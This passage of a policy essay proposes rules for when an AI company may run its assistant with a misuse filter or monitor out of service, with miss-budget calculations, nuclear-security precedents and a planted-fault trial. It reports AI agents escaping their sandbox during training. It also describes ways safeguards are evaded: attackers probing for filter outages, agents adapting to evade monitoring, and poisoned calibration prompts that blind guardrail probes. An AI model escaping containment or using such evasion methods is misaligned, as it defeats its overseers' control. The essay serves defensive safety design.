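| Filter, with public access | Only to repair the filter | Monitor catches at least 150 of the 200 test requests, and alerts reach staff | Simple filter for forbidden patterns; no new accounts | Safety lead and duty engineer | 3 days | Filter passes its test on every route to the model |
| Filter, with vetted users only | Yes | Same as above | Identity checks; no web access or code execution | Safety lead and duty engineer | 7 days | Same as above, before public access returns |
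| Monitor | Yes | Filter passes its test on every route to the model | No tools that act outside the chat; store conversations | Safety lead and duty engineer | 8 hours | Monitor passes its test, then searches the stored conversations |
| Staff who handle alerts | Yes | A test alert automatically suspends a test account | Automatic suspension after every serious alert | Safety lead and duty engineer | 12 hours | A person acknowledges a test alert and can suspend an account |
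| Filter and monitor together | Never | None | Close the service | Nobody | None | Both pass their tests before the service reopens |

The last row is an absolute ban because the only remaining protection would be the model's own training, and nobody would be checking whether it worked. The company must close the service even if both outages are brief and each would be acceptable alone.

Several of the compensating measures take tools away from the model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking whether a system needs each tool for its task and giving it only the permissions the task requires. This is sensible at any time but particularly useful during an outage, because staff can remove a tool much faster than they can build a new filter.

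Suppose an update makes the filter block ordinary medical questions. The duty engineer first lists every service that uses the filter, including the developer interface and the fallback model. They then send the 200 test requests through the live monitor and confirm that the alerts reach someone who can act. The safety lead approves the outage, and software applies the restrictions. The filter's off switch works only after all these steps, so that the system doesn't run for even a few minutes with the filter off and no restrictions.

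When the allowed time ends, the software should restore the old filter or close the service without waiting for a decision. A written rule may not be enough, since an OpenAI training run in September continued for hours after an alert, despite the 30-minute limit that eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* had described. OpenAI later announced Control Room, which shows that software can enforce a stop order. The same approach could enforce a time limit.

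### Setting the time limit with a miss budget

The three-day limit in the first row comes from a calculation. Suppose the filter and monitor together miss 3% of dangerous requests, while the monitor alone misses 20%. If the assistant receives 10 dangerous requests a day, an average of 0.3 normally get past both safeguards. With the filter off, 2 get past the monitor, so the outage adds 1.7 misses a day.

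A *miss budget* is the number of additional misses the company is willing to accept. The allowed time is then:

miss budget / (dangerous requests per day × (miss rate during the outage − normal miss rate))

A budget of 5 gives 5 / (10 × 0.17), or about three days. Nuclear plants calculate their flexible deadlines in a similar way. The company's calculation leaves out any benefit from the pattern filter or the ban on new accounts, because the company may not know how much they help.

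| Situation with the filter off | Added misses per day | Time to use up a budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | 1.7 | 2.9 days |
| Vetted users only, 1 dangerous request a day | 0.17 | 29 days |
| Public access, monitor misses 25% | 2.2 | 2.3 days |
| Public access, dangerous requests triple during the outage | 5.7 | 21 hours |

Restricting access to vetted users extends the calculated time to 29 days, but a fixed cap, here seven days, should end the outage sooner. The 29-day estimate assumes vetting works as well as the company hopes, and a single stolen account could make it wrong.

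By this arithmetic, the company also has little reason to finish the repair. With vetted users and no filter, the assistant misses 0.2 dangerous requests a day, fewer than the 0.3 it misses when it is open to everyone with both safeguards working. Compared with ordinary service, the outage adds no misses and could last indefinitely. The 29-day figure comes from comparing the outage with a service for vetted users that still has its filter.

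One budget should cover all filter outages in a quarter. Otherwise, staff could end an outage after three days and start another the next morning with a new budget. If the first outage lasts two days, it uses 3.4 of the 5 permitted misses. The remaining 1.6 allow about 23 more hours of outage with public access.

The calculation counts all misses equally, although help with a scam email is much less serious than help with a biological weapon. For the most dangerous requests, the acceptable budget may be zero, which would rule out public access without the filter. The company would also need to measure how the filter performs alone before setting a budget for a monitor outage, because the two miss rates in the example don't show this.

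The closest published precedent is a hypothetical safety case, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It sets a limit on the expected harm from misuse, and the developer keeps testing the safeguards after release. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed the limit, it has a month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. In the paper's simulation of a new technique suddenly defeating all the safeguards at once, the risk took three months to pass the limit.

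Clymer and colleagues use a month, much longer than three days, because they modelled inexperienced people who need more than two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm. They call the month arbitrary and say their method may not suit harms that happen faster. They also recommend practising the response before release. A drill could show, for instance, that restricting access takes six hours when the plan assumes ten minutes.

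### Attackers can choose their moment

People who want to misuse an AI model may look for times when its safeguards are weak, whereas a pipe is no more likely to break because a pump is out for maintenance. Someone could send the same forbidden request every few minutes and learn within minutes that the filter is off. If dangerous requests tripled during the outage, the budget would run out in less than a day. This is a serious objection to borrowing time limits from industries that mostly deal with accidental failures.

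Nuclear security is a better model here than nuclear safety, because guards and alarms must also stop people who look for gaps. The US regulation requires plants to replace lost protection with equivalent temporary measures within set times. Staff must test intrusion alarms at least every seven days, and repaired security equipment before returning it to service. A plant may suspend security measures without equivalent replacements only in emergencies or severe weather, and must report the suspension.

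Yadav (2026), in *Methodology for Risk Informed Assessment of Physical Security Compensatory Measures*, reports that security equipment at a single facility is degraded or broken for a total of more than 2,000 hours a year. Plants have traditionally posted guards as soon as equipment fails. Yadav proposes calculating how much each fault reduces the chance of stopping an attack, then requiring a substitute immediately, within 36 hours or within 72 hours, depending on the result. So far Yadav has tried this on a simulated plant. Changes the NRC proposed in *Modernizing security requirements* (2026) may also make the regulation more flexible.

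The first row of the proposed table fails the standard of equivalent protection, since the monitor alone misses nearly seven times as many dangerous requests as the two safeguards together. The second row could pass if vetting cuts dangerous requests to a tenth. A company whose assistant could help cause a catastrophe should therefore delete the first row and restrict access before every filter outage. That would be expensive, but it would also give the company a reason to maintain a spare filter.

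An AI agent may itself be the attacker. One method Carlucci and colleagues used assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and they warn that this assumption doesn't hold for an agent that deliberately adapts to evade monitoring. The software that enforces the check must therefore run where the agent can't change it, and an agent shouldn't be able to request or approve an outage.

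### Failure rates are poorly known

Engineers can count how often diesel generators fail to start, but nobody has a comparable record for AI safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards by likelihood because estimates from public information would give a false impression of precision. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested.

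The miss budget could easily create this false precision. If the monitor actually misses 50% of new attacks, the outage adds 4.7 misses a day, and the budget lasts about 26 hours instead of three days.

Most of the check doesn't need a failure rate. Airlines' equipment lists have no standard requirement for one, and the proposed table can work the same way. The company can then use the miss budget only to shorten a fixed time limit. If the company hasn't measured the monitor's performance recently, it should assume that the monitor catches nothing and restrict access accordingly.

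A pass mark can also allow for chance. A monitor that misses 20% of requests like those in the test set would fail the 150-out-of-200 test only about 3% of the time, while one that had deteriorated and missed 35% would pass less than 1% of the time. But attackers keep inventing new kinds of request, so testers need to replace part of the set regularly to avoid checking only whether the monitor still recognises old attacks.

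A list still relies on judgement, because someone has to decide whether the monitor is independent enough of the filter to stand in for it. If that person is confident but wrong, the mistake would affect every later outage.

### Models change faster than the list

An AI company may replace its model several times a year, whereas an airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades. Replacing a model can affect its safeguards in ways that are hard to see. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag a prompt when its danger score reaches a threshold. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds.

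In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison, it fell by at least half, which made the safeguard more permissive than its owner intended. All 18 passed a common check of whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones.

In the worst case, a service with a million harmless requests a day would get about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. Engineers would then be under pressure to switch the safeguard off, so a model update could cause the outage that the check has to manage.

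Shire and Kim found that a simple repair, resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts, brought false alarms back to the target. But if an attacker had replaced 1% of those stored prompts with carefully chosen harmful ones, the repaired probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts, and its false-alarm rate would not reveal the problem.

In a separate experiment, an attacker who controlled the model update sometimes weakened detection of one category of harm. Checks that didn't use labelled examples missed this, while a test with known harmful prompts from every category found it. A return-to-service check therefore needs both harmful and harmless examples, and the company should store them where the people and agents who maintain the safeguard can't alter them.

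The proposed conditions lapse after every model update, and software can rerun the tests before the conditions apply again. Fuller reviews can't keep up with frequent releases. Barrett and colleagues needed six people and about four person-months to review one safety case. It would be more practical to reserve outside review for specified changes, such as giving the assistant a new tool, and to run only automatic tests after other updates. But small updates that don't trigger a review could add up to a large change. A yearly review of the whole list would limit this risk.

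### The developer approves its own exceptions

A company that loses money whenever its assistant is offline has an incentive to find safeguard outages acceptable. The safety lead may be independent of the product team but still works for the company, and so may share that incentive.

Outsiders can approve the list in advance and inspect how the company uses it, as American regulators do with airlines. They can't realistically approve every outage, since a filter may fail in the middle of the night. In nuclear security, the regulator must approve an alternative form of protection before a plant adopts it. People independent of those who run the security programme must also review each part of the programme at least every two years.

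Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving auditors the number and age of exceptions to normal permissions. Exceptions can accumulate for months while staff delete monitoring rules that have caught nothing and reviewers fall behind a growing volume of code. Each change may look reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. A public log of current exceptions would help attackers, so Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing only totals or redacted figures and giving the full records to an auditor in confidence.

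Outside review can have some effect. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk from models that automate research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the updated review. In September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but NPR noted that evaluators face an uneven balance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

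OpenAI's terms for outside assessors illustrate the problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI limits which employees the assessors may speak to and often approves the members of their teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* are less one-sided. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

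An auditor of the proposed check would need less access than this, mainly the approved list and an outage record that software sends automatically. The company shouldn't be able to edit the record or choose which outages the auditor sees. Even so, an auditor who can't require changes only makes it harder for the company to hide a bad exception. A regulator that could reject the list would provide stronger oversight, but no AI developer currently needs a regulator's approval before running with a safeguard off.

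### A trial with planted faults

The company could test the check by deliberately planting faults in its safeguards and counting how many its staff find. Suitable faults would include:

- a monitor that no longer receives conversations from one product
- a filter that labels every request safe
- a probe that still uses the threshold for the previous model
- a customer exemption that should have ended last month

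The faults would affect only test accounts that the company controls, and real users' requests would still pass through working safeguards. A few people would hold the list of faults, and software would remove each fault after 24 hours.

Whenever a team planned to take a safeguard out of service, a computer would randomly assign that outage to the company's existing procedure or to the new check. It would also randomly select some outages for a planted fault in one of the remaining safeguards. Staff would know about the trial but not which outages had a planted fault. If they began to use the new methods under the old procedure, the company could randomly assign whole teams instead of individual outages.

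The main result would be the share of planted faults that staff found before the outage began. In the Heidelberg experiment, 28 doctors did the recommended check but only one noticed the wrongly connected hoses, so counting completed forms would be misleading. If the existing procedure finds 25% of faults and the new check finds 50%, the company would need about 58 planted faults under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting that many faults is far more practical than waiting for enough to occur naturally.

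The company should also record how long the missed faults would have lasted, how often staff reported a healthy safeguard as broken, and how many hours of service it lost to the check. It should compare software logs with the register of outages, because staff may switch safeguards off without declaring it if the new check is too slow. The company could then end up with more hidden outages even though the declared ones look safer.

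OpenAI did something similar when it replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face intrusion through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. The replay tested whether a working monitor would detect a known attack, whereas the proposed trial would test whether staff notice that the monitor has stopped working.

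Planted faults are an imperfect test because people who know about a trial may look harder than usual, and the trial will include only faults that somebody thought of. Outside reviewers could design some of the faults, which would at least add problems the company hadn't considered. The company should also decide in advance what result would count as success. If the new check finds no more faults than the old procedure, the company should drop it and put the effort into automatic tests.
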